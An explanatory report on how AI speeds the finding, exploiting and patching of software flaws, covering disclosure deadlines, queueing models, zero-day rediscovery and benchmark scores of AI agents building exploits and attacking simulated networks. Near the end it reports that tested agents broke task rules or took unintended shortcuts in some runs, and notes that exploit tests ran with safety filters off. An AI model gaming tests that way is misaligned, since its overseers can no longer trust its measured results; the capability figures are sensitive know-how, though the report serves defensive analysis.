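# Where AI speeds up the finding, exploiting and fixing of software vulnerabilities, and who benefits

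## The stages from discovery to installed fix

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program should not allow, such as reading another person's files or taking control of a machine. Attackers look for these flaws to use them, while software makers and security researchers look for them to remove them. Both sides now have large language models, AI systems that read and write text and computer code, and these models became much better at finding vulnerabilities during 2026. But finding a flaw protects people only once a corrected version of the software is running on their machines. Getting from discovery to that point takes several steps, carried out by different people, and AI may speed up some of them far more than others.

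CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the usual stages in order: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and software makers handle vulnerability reports. Remediation normally produces a patch, which is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Deployment here means installing the patch on the machines that run the software.

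### One flaw from start to finish

Suppose a free, open-source library for opening image files (ready-made code that other programs include) mishandles certain malformed images. Anyone who sends such an image can take over the program that opens it. The flaw and its dates are fictional.

A researcher discovers the problem on 2 March and reports it privately the next day to the library's maintainers, the people (often volunteers) responsible for the project. The maintainers then validate the report, a job also called triage. They check whether the flaw is real, whether data from an outsider can reach the faulty code, and how much damage could follow. Some reports turn out to be false positives, but by 10 March the maintainers have confirmed this one. Then they write a patch and test that it does not break the programs that depend on the library. Hurried patches can be faulty. Project Zero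 (2019), a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used software, cites several first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability. The maintainers release the corrected version on 20 April, with a public notice.

Their part is then over, but the flaw is still on almost every machine that had it. A phone maker has to put the new version into its next update. A hospital's technicians first have to find out which of their systems contain the library. A company that copied the library into a cheap security camera years ago may never do anything. In CERT/CC's table of roles, the finder, the vendor (the software's maker) and the coordinator all have tasks in the earlier phases, but only the deployer (whoever runs the machine) has one in the last phase.

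An attacker can enter well before 20 April by finding the same flaw independently. It is then a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no patch exists when someone finds or uses it, so even a careful owner has nothing to install. From 20 April, an attacker can also locate the flaw by comparing the old version with the patched one, then build an exploit, a working way of using the vulnerability to gain access or control. Project Zero reports that attackers do this routinely and quickly work out the full details, even when the vendor and the researcher withhold them. For open-source projects, the team treats a public change to the code as roughly equivalent to announcing the flaw. Once the patch is out, the flaw is an n-day, meaning that it is publicly known and usually has a patch, which many machines still lack. Months later, the unpatched camera is still as vulnerable as it was in March, and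 an attacker may need no skill to break in because exploits circulate.

The order of events therefore matters, and a good order takes work. In *On the Desirability of Possible Histories*, CERT/CC counts attacks that come before the vendor knows of the flaw among the bad cases, and a fix that reaches machines before any attack or public exploit among the very desirable ones. As a baseline, CERT/CC calculated what would happen if each next event in a case occurred at random. The vendor would learn of the flaw before any attack in 75% of histories, but owners would have the fix in place before the public knew of the flaw in only 3.7%. These figures are model results, not observations. In real cases, CERT/CC notes, phases can also occur out of the order given above or recur, for instance when each recipient of a report validates it afresh.

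### Disclosure and the 90-day convention

The researcher in the example could have chosen full disclosure, publishing her finding on 2 March and warning users and attackers on the same day. She could also have told the maintainers and left the timing to them. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, sometimes with the help of an intermediary such as CERT/CC, and publishes it only after a patch is released or an agreed time has passed. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes coordinated disclosure with a fixed period for the vendor as the usual practice today.

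Project Zero's researchers adopted a fixed deadline out of frustration, after letting vendors set the date for over a decade. Many fixes had taken more than six months, and some never came. Google (2015) listed the deadlines then in use, 90 days at Yahoo and 120 at the Zero Day Initiative, and extended Project Zero's own 90-day rule to the rest of the company. Ninety days became the common reference point. By July 2025 Project Zero had applied that deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published only 95 of them without a patch. This sample is a favorable one, since the team acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline. Broader public records show a similar pattern, however. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures*, a 2024 analysis of 312 flaws, reports that a fix was available, though not necessarily installed,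 before disclosure in 268 cases, or 86%.

One objection to disclosure deadlines is that they sometimes make a flaw public before anyone has fixed it. Project Zero answered that turning one of its reports into a practical attack took a lot more work, and that anyone able to do that work could have found a similar flaw anyway. That answer depends on exploits being hard to build, and AI may be making them easier. The team now puts more weight on a different argument. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that language models have made it more likely that several parties, including malicious ones, will find the same bug, so keeping it secret for 90 days gives less protection than it used to.

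Her post of 13 November 2026 replaced the team's earlier rule. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a patch within 90 days, the team waited 30 more days before publishing the details, to give users time to install it. A flaw patched on day 47 was published on day 77. Project Zero now publishes a fixed number of days after the report, whether or not a patch exists: 90 days at present, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) brings in shorter periods sooner, on 1 January 2027: 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest. The company will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure. Both organisations keep a separate seven-day rule for flaws that attackers are already using.

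The fictional maintainers released their patch 48 days after the report. They would have met a 90-day deadline, but with a 30-day deadline the flaw would have been public for 18 days before the patch came out. Vendors raised this concern with Project Zero, which is why it is shortening its deadline in steps. Shorter deadlines also put more pressure on maintainers who already face a growing number of reports.

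### CVE numbers and lists of exploited flaws

The CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives publicly known flaws common names. According to *CVE* (Rijo, 2026), the non-profit MITRE has run the catalogue since 1999, and it has grown from 321 entries to more than 300,000. Vendors, open-source projects, research groups and others can apply for the authority to assign CVE numbers, and a published entry needs a description and at least one public reference. The number of new entries therefore measures reporting, and it can rise because software has got worse, people search harder, or more organisations file entries.

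Most entries contain no information about attacks, so separate lists track known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEVs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the official US list, which it set up in November 2021 through *BOD 22-01*, an order to federal agencies. The security firm VulnCheck keeps another. The two lists can differ, so a count of KEVs means little without the name of the list.

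CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for adding a flaw to the agency's list of exploited vulnerabilities: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear action that owners can take, such as installing an update. Failed attempts count as exploitation if someone ran malicious code against a real system or a decoy. Scanning for vulnerable machines and researchers' demonstrations do not count. The list omits flaws whose exploitation nobody has detected and flaws that have no remedy, so it is better evidence that attackers used a given flaw than that they didn't use the others.

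### The exposure window

A machine is in danger from the day someone has a working exploit until the day its owner installs the patch. The length of that period is the exposure window:

exposure window = date the machine gets the patch − date an exploit exists

A negative result means that the patch was installed before attackers had an exploit, so the window never opened. The date on which the maintainers release the patch is not in the formula and matters only because it affects the other two dates. Nobody can install a patch before its release, and the release may give attackers what they need to build the exploit.

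Suppose the image library is used by a phone that updates itself two days after any release, and by an office server that gets its updates when a contractor visits, on 27 July. Suppose also that an AI model could help the maintainers release the patch three weeks sooner, on 30 March instead of 20 April.

| Attacker's route | Patch released | Exploit exists | Phone's window | Server's window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
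| Studies the patch for a week | 20 April | 27 April | None | 91 days |
| Studies the patch for a week | 30 March | 6 April | None | 112 days |
| Found the flaw independently | 20 April | 16 March | 37 days | 133 days |
| Found the flaw independently | 30 March | 16 March | 16 days | 133 days |

If the attacker already had an exploit, the faster patch shortens the phone's window by 21 days but doesn't change the server's. If the attacker works from the patch, the faster patch lengthens the server's window by 21 days, because the exploit is ready three weeks earlier and the contractor still comes on the same date. If the contractor came three weeks earlier, the server's window would be 21 days shorter in every row.

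Attackers probably need less than the assumed week to study the patch. Silvanovich considers zero time from patch to exploitation a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attackers today. Under that model, the window for an n-day is the owner's delay in installing the patch, which is two days for the phone and, with the 20 April patch, 98 days for the server.

In practice, nobody outside the attacker's circle knows when an exploit first existed, so researchers measure the time to exploit instead. This is the time from a flaw's publication or patch to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. The starting date can also be uncertain, because a fix and the notices about it may appear in different places hours or days apart, and a few days matter when the interval is short.

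Governments have begun to push for faster installation. In June, CISA (2026) replaced its 2021 order with a new directive, citing the chance that AI will further shorten the time between patch and exploit. The directive ranks flaws by four factors: whether the machine is publicly reachable, whether the flaw is on CISA's KEV list, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives. The most dangerous combinations carry a three-day deadline (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). Federal agencies must also check those machines for signs of intrusion, because patching a flaw rarely removes an attacker who has already used it.

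### Earlier tools, and what counts as uplift

Automation in this field is much older than language models. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. A fuzzer can run for weeks unattended, but it tests only the code its inputs happen to reach, and it tends to miss flaws that cause no crash, such as a missing permission check. Static analysis examines code without running it and flags suspicious patterns. It can cover a whole program, but it produces many warnings about code that no attacker could use. Both methods left most of the explaining and repairing to people. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of practitioners published between 2010 and 2025. The most persistent complaints were about scarce expertise and time, unclear responsibility, poorly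 coordinated processes, and tools that were hard to understand or fit into daily work, most of which better detection would do little to fix.

The gain from AI should be measured against the best alternative without it. This gain, called uplift, can be time saved, lower cost, a higher success rate or more people able to do the task.

If a model finds a flaw in two hours, the time saved depends on how long a skilled person with a fuzzer would have needed, and on how many hours someone then spends weeding out the model's false positives. Even at a few dollars of computing per report, the process can be expensive if only one report in fifty is real and a specialist has to read them all. If people using AI complete 60 of 100 tasks and comparable people without it complete 50, the uplift is ten percentage points. A test that reports only the 60 measures what the model and its users can do together,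 but not how much the model added.

The number of capable people is the hardest to measure, because it requires testing beginners both with and without a model. An expert who succeeds with a model's help may have supplied skills that a beginner lacks. Reports of real-world use also leave the number uncertain. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in their operations. Those groups may have worked faster, reached targets otherwise beyond them, or merely changed tools.

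### Who might gain

Large vendors such as Google, Microsoft and Apple employ security teams, own the code they repair and can often send patches straight to users' devices, so they can benefit from gains at any stage. Volunteer maintainers, whose code may be used in thousands of products, can validate reports and write patches but have no say in when users install them. Ordinary organisations (hospitals, schools, town councils, most companies) write little of the software they depend on. They benefit from faster discovery and repair only once they install the fixes, which they have to fit around staff shortages and systems they cannot easily switch off.

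Attackers differ as much as defenders do. Criminals mostly want many victims at low cost, so n-days suit them. Project Zero observed that opportunistic attackers preferred to wait for published flaws that needed little extra work, or for someone else's finished exploit to leak. States can pay specialists to find zero-days and can spend months on one target. In 2015 Google judged that the offensive side invested considerably more in vulnerability research than the defensive side, and that advanced attackers often already knew of the flaws its researchers found in prominent software. AI may mainly help such states find more zero-days for the same money, while it could let criminal groups build exploits from patches instead of waiting for a leak.

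## Mathematical models of the race to fix

AI may help researchers find flaws faster and maintainers fix them faster, but the two gains don't necessarily cancel out. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple way to work out how long flaws stay open when the rate of finding or fixing them changes.

### A queue of flaws

Suppose that confirmed flaws reach a team of maintainers at an average rate of λ (lambda) per month, and that the team can fix μ (mu) per month when it has enough work. Suppose also that the team handles one flaw at a time in order of arrival, and that both the gaps between arrivals and the fixing times vary at random (precisely, they follow exponential distributions). Then, in the long run,

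average time to a fix = 1/(μ − λ)

The difference μ − λ is the team's spare capacity. Multiplying the average time by λ gives the average number of flaws open at any moment.

| Case | λ per month | μ per month | Average time to a fix | Flaws open on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 10 | 0.5 months | 4 |
| Both rates double | 16 | 20 | 0.25 months | 4 |
| Only arrivals rise, by 20% | 9.6 | 10 | 2.5 months | 24 |
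| Arrivals equal capacity | 10 | 10 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

If AI doubles both rates, each flaw stays open for half as long. If it raises only the arrival rate, a 20% increase keeps each flaw open five times as long, because it uses up most of the team's spare capacity. In the last row, the team can fix exactly as many flaws as arrive, but it still falls behind because arrivals are uneven. It runs out of work in a quiet week and cannot get that time back in a busy one.

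A fix here means a released patch. Each patch then joins a second queue, for the technicians who install it. When both of the maintainers' rates double, they release 16 patches a month instead of eight. A hospital that needs all of them and can install ten a month could keep up before, but now falls six patches further behind every month.

### AI on one side or on both

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) adds attackers to the queue. A flaw leaves the queue when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it, whichever happens first. Defenders have a fixed total capacity, while exploits become more frequent as open flaws accumulate. Without AI, five flaws arrive per unit of time, defenders can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. If AI makes arrivals, attacks and patching all four times as fast, exploits also rise fourfold, to 8.24.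 If defenders go without AI, exploits rise to 13.23.

These figures are somewhat too low under the model's rules. If five flaws arrive and defenders patch at most 2.5, at least 2.5 must be exploited in the long run. The same calculation gives at least 10 exploits when both sides use AI and at least 17.5 when only attackers do, so the pattern still holds.

With AI on both sides, exploitation rises fourfold only because four times as many flaws enter the queue. Attackers still exploit the same share of them, about 41% on the published figures. Yun and colleagues count both the creation and the discovery of a flaw as an arrival. AI that introduces four times as many flaws could keep up that flow indefinitely, whereas AI that only finds old flaws sooner would eventually have fewer left to find.

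In real software, attackers can keep exploiting a flaw after its first use. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this by letting attackers exploit a flaw repeatedly until defenders have discovered and patched it. Some attackers arrive independently, and others are attracted by attackers already there. Each one exploits the flaw once and leaves. The number of attackers on a flaw therefore follows a branching process, which biologists also use to model growing populations. Let g be the rate at which each attacker attracts others minus the rate at which each one leaves. When g is positive, the average number of attackers grows roughly like e^(gt), where t is the age of the flaw.

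Now write λ for the rate at which new flaws arise, μ for the patching rate, and d for the rate at which defenders discover any given flaw. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

d > g and μ − λ > g

The chance that a flaw is still open at age t shrinks at a rate set by the slower of the two defensive steps. If the number of attackers grows faster than that chance shrinks, the average number of exploits per flaw is infinite, because a few flaws that stay open for a very long time dominate it. Each flaw is still exploited only a finite number of times.

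In the paper's numerical example without AI, attackers grow at g = 0.15. Defenders stay just ahead, with a discovery rate of 0.25 and spare patching capacity of 0.20 (μ = 1, λ = 0.8), and the average flaw is exploited 34 times. AI then doubles the defenders' discovery and patching rates, and the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others. Spare patching capacity rises to 1.2 because the number of new flaws stays the same. But discovery rises only to 0.5, while g rises to 0.55. Discovery is now the limiting step instead of patching, and the expected number of exploits is unbounded.

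This result depends heavily on what AI leaves unchanged. To isolate the other effects, Cosandal and colleagues hold constant, at 0.25, the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and leaves, so "doubling" the offence makes g almost four times as large. If attackers also exploited and left twice as fast, g would be 0.30, and the same formula would give about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. If the number of new flaws doubled as well, the answer would be exactly 34 again, because doubling every rate makes the same events happen twice as fast. The average is also unbounded only if attackers keep attracting others indefinitely. In the paper's alternative version, in which attackers' interest fades, the average stays finite.

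A more robust finding is that defenders with a fixed budget do best when the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity, provided that a unit of discovery speed costs as much as a unit of patching speed. Spending more on the faster step helps little while the other is behind.

Researchers can measure much of the defenders' side of these models. Yun and colleagues used the report and fix dates of 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects, which Google's fuzzing service recorded between December 2016 and May 2024. Fixing times were heavy-tailed: very long delays were much more common than an exponential distribution allows. The formula 1/(μ − λ) is therefore a better guide to the direction of change than to the length of any real wait. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) used report and fix dates to estimate the number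 of people at work and their output, with 91–96% accuracy, for open-source software and for a logistics company's security tickets. Its data don't cover exploitation. The attackers' rates and the AI multipliers in the cases above, which determine who wins, are all assumptions.

### When more searching helps the defender

An older model leaves out queues and asks who gains when both sides simply search harder. In Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, a program contains N flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find A of them, and the defender's is enough to find D. Each side finds a random selection, and the attacker gets a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. For efforts up to N, the expected number of zero-days is

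A × (N − D)/N

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 20, the attacker can expect 16 zero-days, because the defender has found only a fifth of the attacker's 20. If each side finds 50, the number rises to 25. If each finds 80, it falls to 16, and if both find all 100, it falls to zero. Equal growth in effort helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and see the same pattern in ground invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole front.

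A head start for one side can matter more than the total effort. If there are 100 flaws and the two sides search independently, a defender who finds 80 while the attacker finds 20 leaves the attacker with four zero-days on average. If the attacker finds 80 and the defender 20, the attacker has 64.

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort, and that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds with diminishing returns and some overlap between the searches. They call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, and expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

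The model also treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, leaving out the time needed to write and install a patch. If each side finds 80 of 100 flaws, they can expect to have 64 in common. The attacker can still use all 64 on any machine that lacks the patches, so a defender who has found more than half the flaws may be no safer until the patches are written and installed.

### Whether old flaws run out

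If nobody adds new flaws, enough searching must eventually exhaust the old ones. In *There's only so much code*, written for the security group Cisco Talos, Dontje (2026) expects the surge in reported flaws to level off and decline once vendors have cleared the backlog of flaws in old code and built AI checks into how they write new code. The security writer Schneier (2026) also predicts a rise followed by a fall, but says nobody knows how high the peak will be or how quickly the decline will follow.

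Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, puts old and new code into one equation:

change in hidden flaws = newly introduced − discovered − removed undiscovered

Flaws can disappear undiscovered, for example when developers delete old code. Discovery removes a share of the hidden flaws each month, and AI multiplies that share. Only some discoveries need a fix, and these join a queue for a team with limited capacity. The queue will keep growing unless, over the long run, fewer such flaws arrive than the team can handle.

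An example with invented numbers shows how the equation can produce both a surge and a steady flow. Suppose a large program has 1,000 hidden flaws and gains ten more each month, and hidden flaws go away only when someone finds them. Researchers find 1% of the hidden flaws a month, which is ten, and eight of those need fixing. The number of hidden flaws therefore stays constant, and a team that can fix ten a month keeps up. If AI then makes discovery ten times as fast, researchers find 100 flaws in the first month, 80 of which need fixing. Discoveries fall as hidden flaws become scarcer, until about 100 hidden flaws are left. Finding 10% of those is ten a month again, and eight a month reach the team, as before AI. By then, the team has received about 720 more flaws than it would have without AI.

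| Team's capacity | Largest backlog | Time until the backlog clears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fixes a month | about 630 flaws | about 30 years |
| 20 fixes a month | about 385 flaws | about 5 years |
| 50 fixes a month | about 75 flaws | about 1 year |

Faster discovery determines the size of the surge, but once it passes, the number of flaws reaching the team each month depends on how many developers introduce in new code. If they introduced 20 a month instead of ten, 16 would eventually reach the team every month, and a team that can fix only ten would never catch up, however thoroughly researchers had searched the old code. If AI checks cut the number of new flaws from ten a month to five, the number reaching the team would settle at four.

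In Faghani's model, triage also becomes less accurate when more flaws arrive than staff can assess, so dangerous ones wait behind trivial ones. Faghani simulated an organisation of 260 connected systems, using assumed values throughout, and compared remedies when AI made discovery eight times as fast. Doubling the capacity to fix flaws reduced the measure of compromise, weighted by each system's importance, to 0.657. Segmentation, which weakens the connections that let an intruder move between systems, reduced it only to 0.828, and the two together reduced it to 0.623. Faghani concludes that segmentation may reduce risk more than faster patching in networks with a few highly connected systems, but in this simulation faster patching did better.

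It is hard to know how many old flaws remain. At a conference in August 2026, a team from Arizona State University described three rounds of searching in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, the team found around 300 flaws with older GPT models, around 600 after improving the workflow around the models, and about 1,000 after training them on the properties of known flaws. Maintainers cannot have confirmed them all, since the team found them faster than it could write reports. Still, the three rounds suggest that when a search stops finding flaws, the reason may be the limits of its method rather than a lack of flaws in the code.

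Fort, of the security company AISLE, similarly says that AISLE finds zero-days in code that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model has already searched, including the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE has a commercial interest in saying so, but readers can check the finds against public CVE entries. In Faghani's terms, "hidden" flaws are those that today's tools cannot find, so each better tool brings more flaws within reach even if nobody writes new code.

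The future supply of new flaws is just as uncertain. Schneier expects AI to write more secure software as it improves, which would give defenders the advantage in the long run. But his *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* also describes a possible future in which people have AI write programs on demand and delete them after use. Even if each program had few flaws, there could be a great many programs, and nobody may be maintaining them.

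Defenders can also prevent new flaws. Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argues in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that teams should use individual flaws to identify whole classes that they can prevent. He describes an old program whose developers had written every database query by hand, almost always unsafely. The team moved all the queries to one safe function and added an automatic check against the old practice. This removed thousands of flaws in a week or two and kept them from coming back. Such a change reduces both the stock of existing flaws and the arrival of new ones without sending each flaw through the queue. Gaynor concedes that it may delay individual fixes in the short run, and that not every flaw belongs to a class that a team can eliminate.

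### Rediscovery and stockpiles of zero-days

Some states keep zero-days secret to use for spying or sabotage. How long such a stockpile lasts depends on rediscovery, which happens when someone else independently finds the same flaw. The best-known estimate of rediscovery comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND of a private collection of zero-days and their exploits. It defines the collision rate as the percentage of vulnerabilities that others independently discover and disclose within a given period. According to CyberScoop, the rate was 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

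RAND put the average life of a zero-day at 6.9 years, but people in the trade disagreed even then. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that it was closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's collection was small and possibly unusual. (VEP is the US government's procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose.) RAND also counted only flaws that became public, so its figures would leave out cases where a rival intelligence agency found the same flaw and kept quiet.

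AI seems to have made rediscovery much more common, at least among people who report flaws. The Linux kernel developer Willy Tarreau wrote that different people now reported the same bug "on a daily basis", which had never happened before (message reproduced in Willison, 2026). The kernel's documentation now states that several researchers often find the same AI-discovered bug on the same day, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, blames the duplication on people using the same tools. He considers such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", Tom's Hardware reports, and the project tells finders to treat them as public.

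Nobody has turned these observations into a rate comparable with RAND's. They come from one heavily searched program and from people using similar tools, while a state's stockpile may consist largely of flaws that such tools miss. Duplicates also do not prove that a program is running out of flaws. Suppose team A finds 300 flaws and team B finds 400, with 100 in common. Team B has found a third of team A's flaws, so if the searches were independent, its 400 would be about a third of all the flaws, for a total of about 1,200. If both teams used the same model, they would tend to find the same flaws, and this estimate would be too low.

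When attackers and defenders find the same flaws, the overlap helps the defender by leaving the attacker fewer zero-days. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example with 20 discoveries on each side, independent searches leave the attacker with 16 zero-days. If similar tools led both sides to the same 15 flaws, the attacker would have five zero-days.

The effect on a stockpile could be large. Suppose a state holds 100 zero-days and acquires no more. If others rediscover 5.7% a year, 94 are left after one year and 75 after five. If they rediscover 5.7% a month, 49 are left after one year and only three after five. A state that acquires ten a year could maintain a stock of about 175 at the lower rate but only about 15 at the higher one. AI may also help the state find zero-days. If the state found them twelve times as fast, it could maintain about 175 even at the higher rate, but it would lose about half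 of them every year.

A state with such short-lived zero-days would have reason to use them sooner and a weaker case for keeping them secret. Lawfare took RAND's low rediscovery rate to suggest that prompt disclosure brings relatively little benefit, since few others would find the flaw anyway. At a higher rate, a state that keeps a flaw secret is more likely to leave its own hospitals and companies open to attack by someone else who has found it.

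## Controlled tests of finding and exploiting flaws

Mathematical models of the race between attackers and defenders have to assume how much AI speeds up each side. Controlled tests measure part of this by giving AI models the same tasks under the same conditions. Most of these tests supply a known flaw, so we learn more from them about building exploits than about finding flaws.

### What the main tests measure

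The tests use AI agents, language models that can run programs, look at the results and try again over many steps. In *CyberGym* (2025), agents reproduce past flaws in open-source software. Two newer tests require a working exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes ExploitBench, and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) introduces the test of the same name. CVE-Bench covers web applications, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, simulates attacks on whole networks.

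| Test | What the agent gets | What counts as success | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Source code and a written description for each of 1,507 flaws | An input that crashes the flawed version but not the patched one | Reproducing a known flaw, a part of validation |
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications with known flaws | Any one of eight outcomes, such as access to protected files | Exploitation, and in some versions discovery |
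| ExploitBench | The flawed program and the patch for each of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code | Up to 16 separate capabilities, the last being full control of the V8 process | Exploitation of n-days |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a description and a triggering input for each of 898 flaws | Running code without permission by means of the given flaw | Exploitation |
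| The Last Ones (AISI) | Access to a simulated company network | All 32 steps to a complete takeover | Attack after the first break-in |

A crash shows that a flaw is real and that outside data can reach it, but not that an attacker could gain anything from it. On ExploitBench, every model that Cheng and colleagues report on could trigger the given flaws, but most made little or no progress towards an exploit. Of these tests, ExploitBench comes closest to the situation of an attacker working from a newly released patch.

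OpenAI runs 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 applications and gives the agent neither a description of the flaw nor the source code, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The agent therefore has to find the flaw as well as exploit it, but it works from outside a running website, which is a different task from searching through code.

### Scores on supplied flaws

The best agents reproduced about 20% of CyberGym's flaws in 2025. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 81.8%, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 reached 83.8%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, reached 85.6%. Scores probably can't rise much further. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and notes that the best models crash the program over 95% of the time when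 any crash counts as a success.

ExploitGym was much harder when it appeared in May 2026. Its 898 flaws come from ordinary programs (520), V8 (185) and the Linux kernel (193). Each agent had one two-hour attempt per flaw. Wang and colleagues first switched off standard protections that operating systems and browsers use to make flaws harder to exploit, then repeated the successful cases with the protections on.

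| Model | Exploits with protections off | Exploits with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

The protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. An attacker would normally face at least some of these protections, so the right-hand column is the better guide to danger. Its figures may be somewhat too low, because the agents did not try the remaining flaws with protections on, and Mythos Preview, when given six hours, was still adding successes after two. Some of the 898 flaws also cannot lead to code execution. The test's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% can when protections are off, which would make Mythos Preview's 157 successes about 27% of the possible total instead of 17%.

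ExploitBench keeps V8's main protection on, yet Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of 41 cases. The share is higher because ExploitBench contains only flaws that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable. No other model gained full control in any case under the same conditions in May, though one did so twice with a proprietary set-up. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench but gave the transcripts to the test's creators, who verified the results.

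Exploiting flaws with AI already cost little compared with specialist labour. GPT-5.5's runs on ExploitGym cost an estimated $34.55 per flaw on average, including failures, or about $260 per working exploit with protections off. These figures don't measure how much AI improves on human experts, because nobody gave experts the same flaws with the same time limit.

These experiments also ran without the AI companies' safeguards. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit under ordinary instructions. ExploitGym therefore measures what the model can do for someone with special access, or for an attacker who gets round the filters.

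### Attacks on simulated networks

Breaking into one machine is often only the start of an attack. AISI's main simulated network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

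A later version of Mythos Preview finished six out of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The later version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

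No one defends either network, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended organisations once it has access, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Real intruders often have to work slowly to avoid notice, and the simulations do not test how well an agent would do that. AISI said it would add active defences, but as of late October 2026 its blog listed no post about results on defended networks.

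AISI also has a larger set of short tasks, each testing one skill such as analysing a program or attacking a website. It compares models by the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that the tests could no longer measure them properly. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on computing.

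Open-weight models do slightly worse than closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on short tasks GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In The Last Ones it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier.

Agents can also score high by breaking the rules. In AISI's tests of five models, the share of runs with forbidden actions or unintended shortcuts ranged from 7.8% (Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Real attackers aren't bound by a test's rules, so some of these runs may show useful attacking skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure.

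### Epoch AI's combined index

Raw scores from different tests are hard to compare, because 50% on a hard test can mean more than 90% on an easy one. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI therefore combined about fifteen tests into a single cyber index, using a modified version of its general index of AI capability. The general method gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope a. It then looks for the values that come closest to reproducing all the known scores through the formula

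expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

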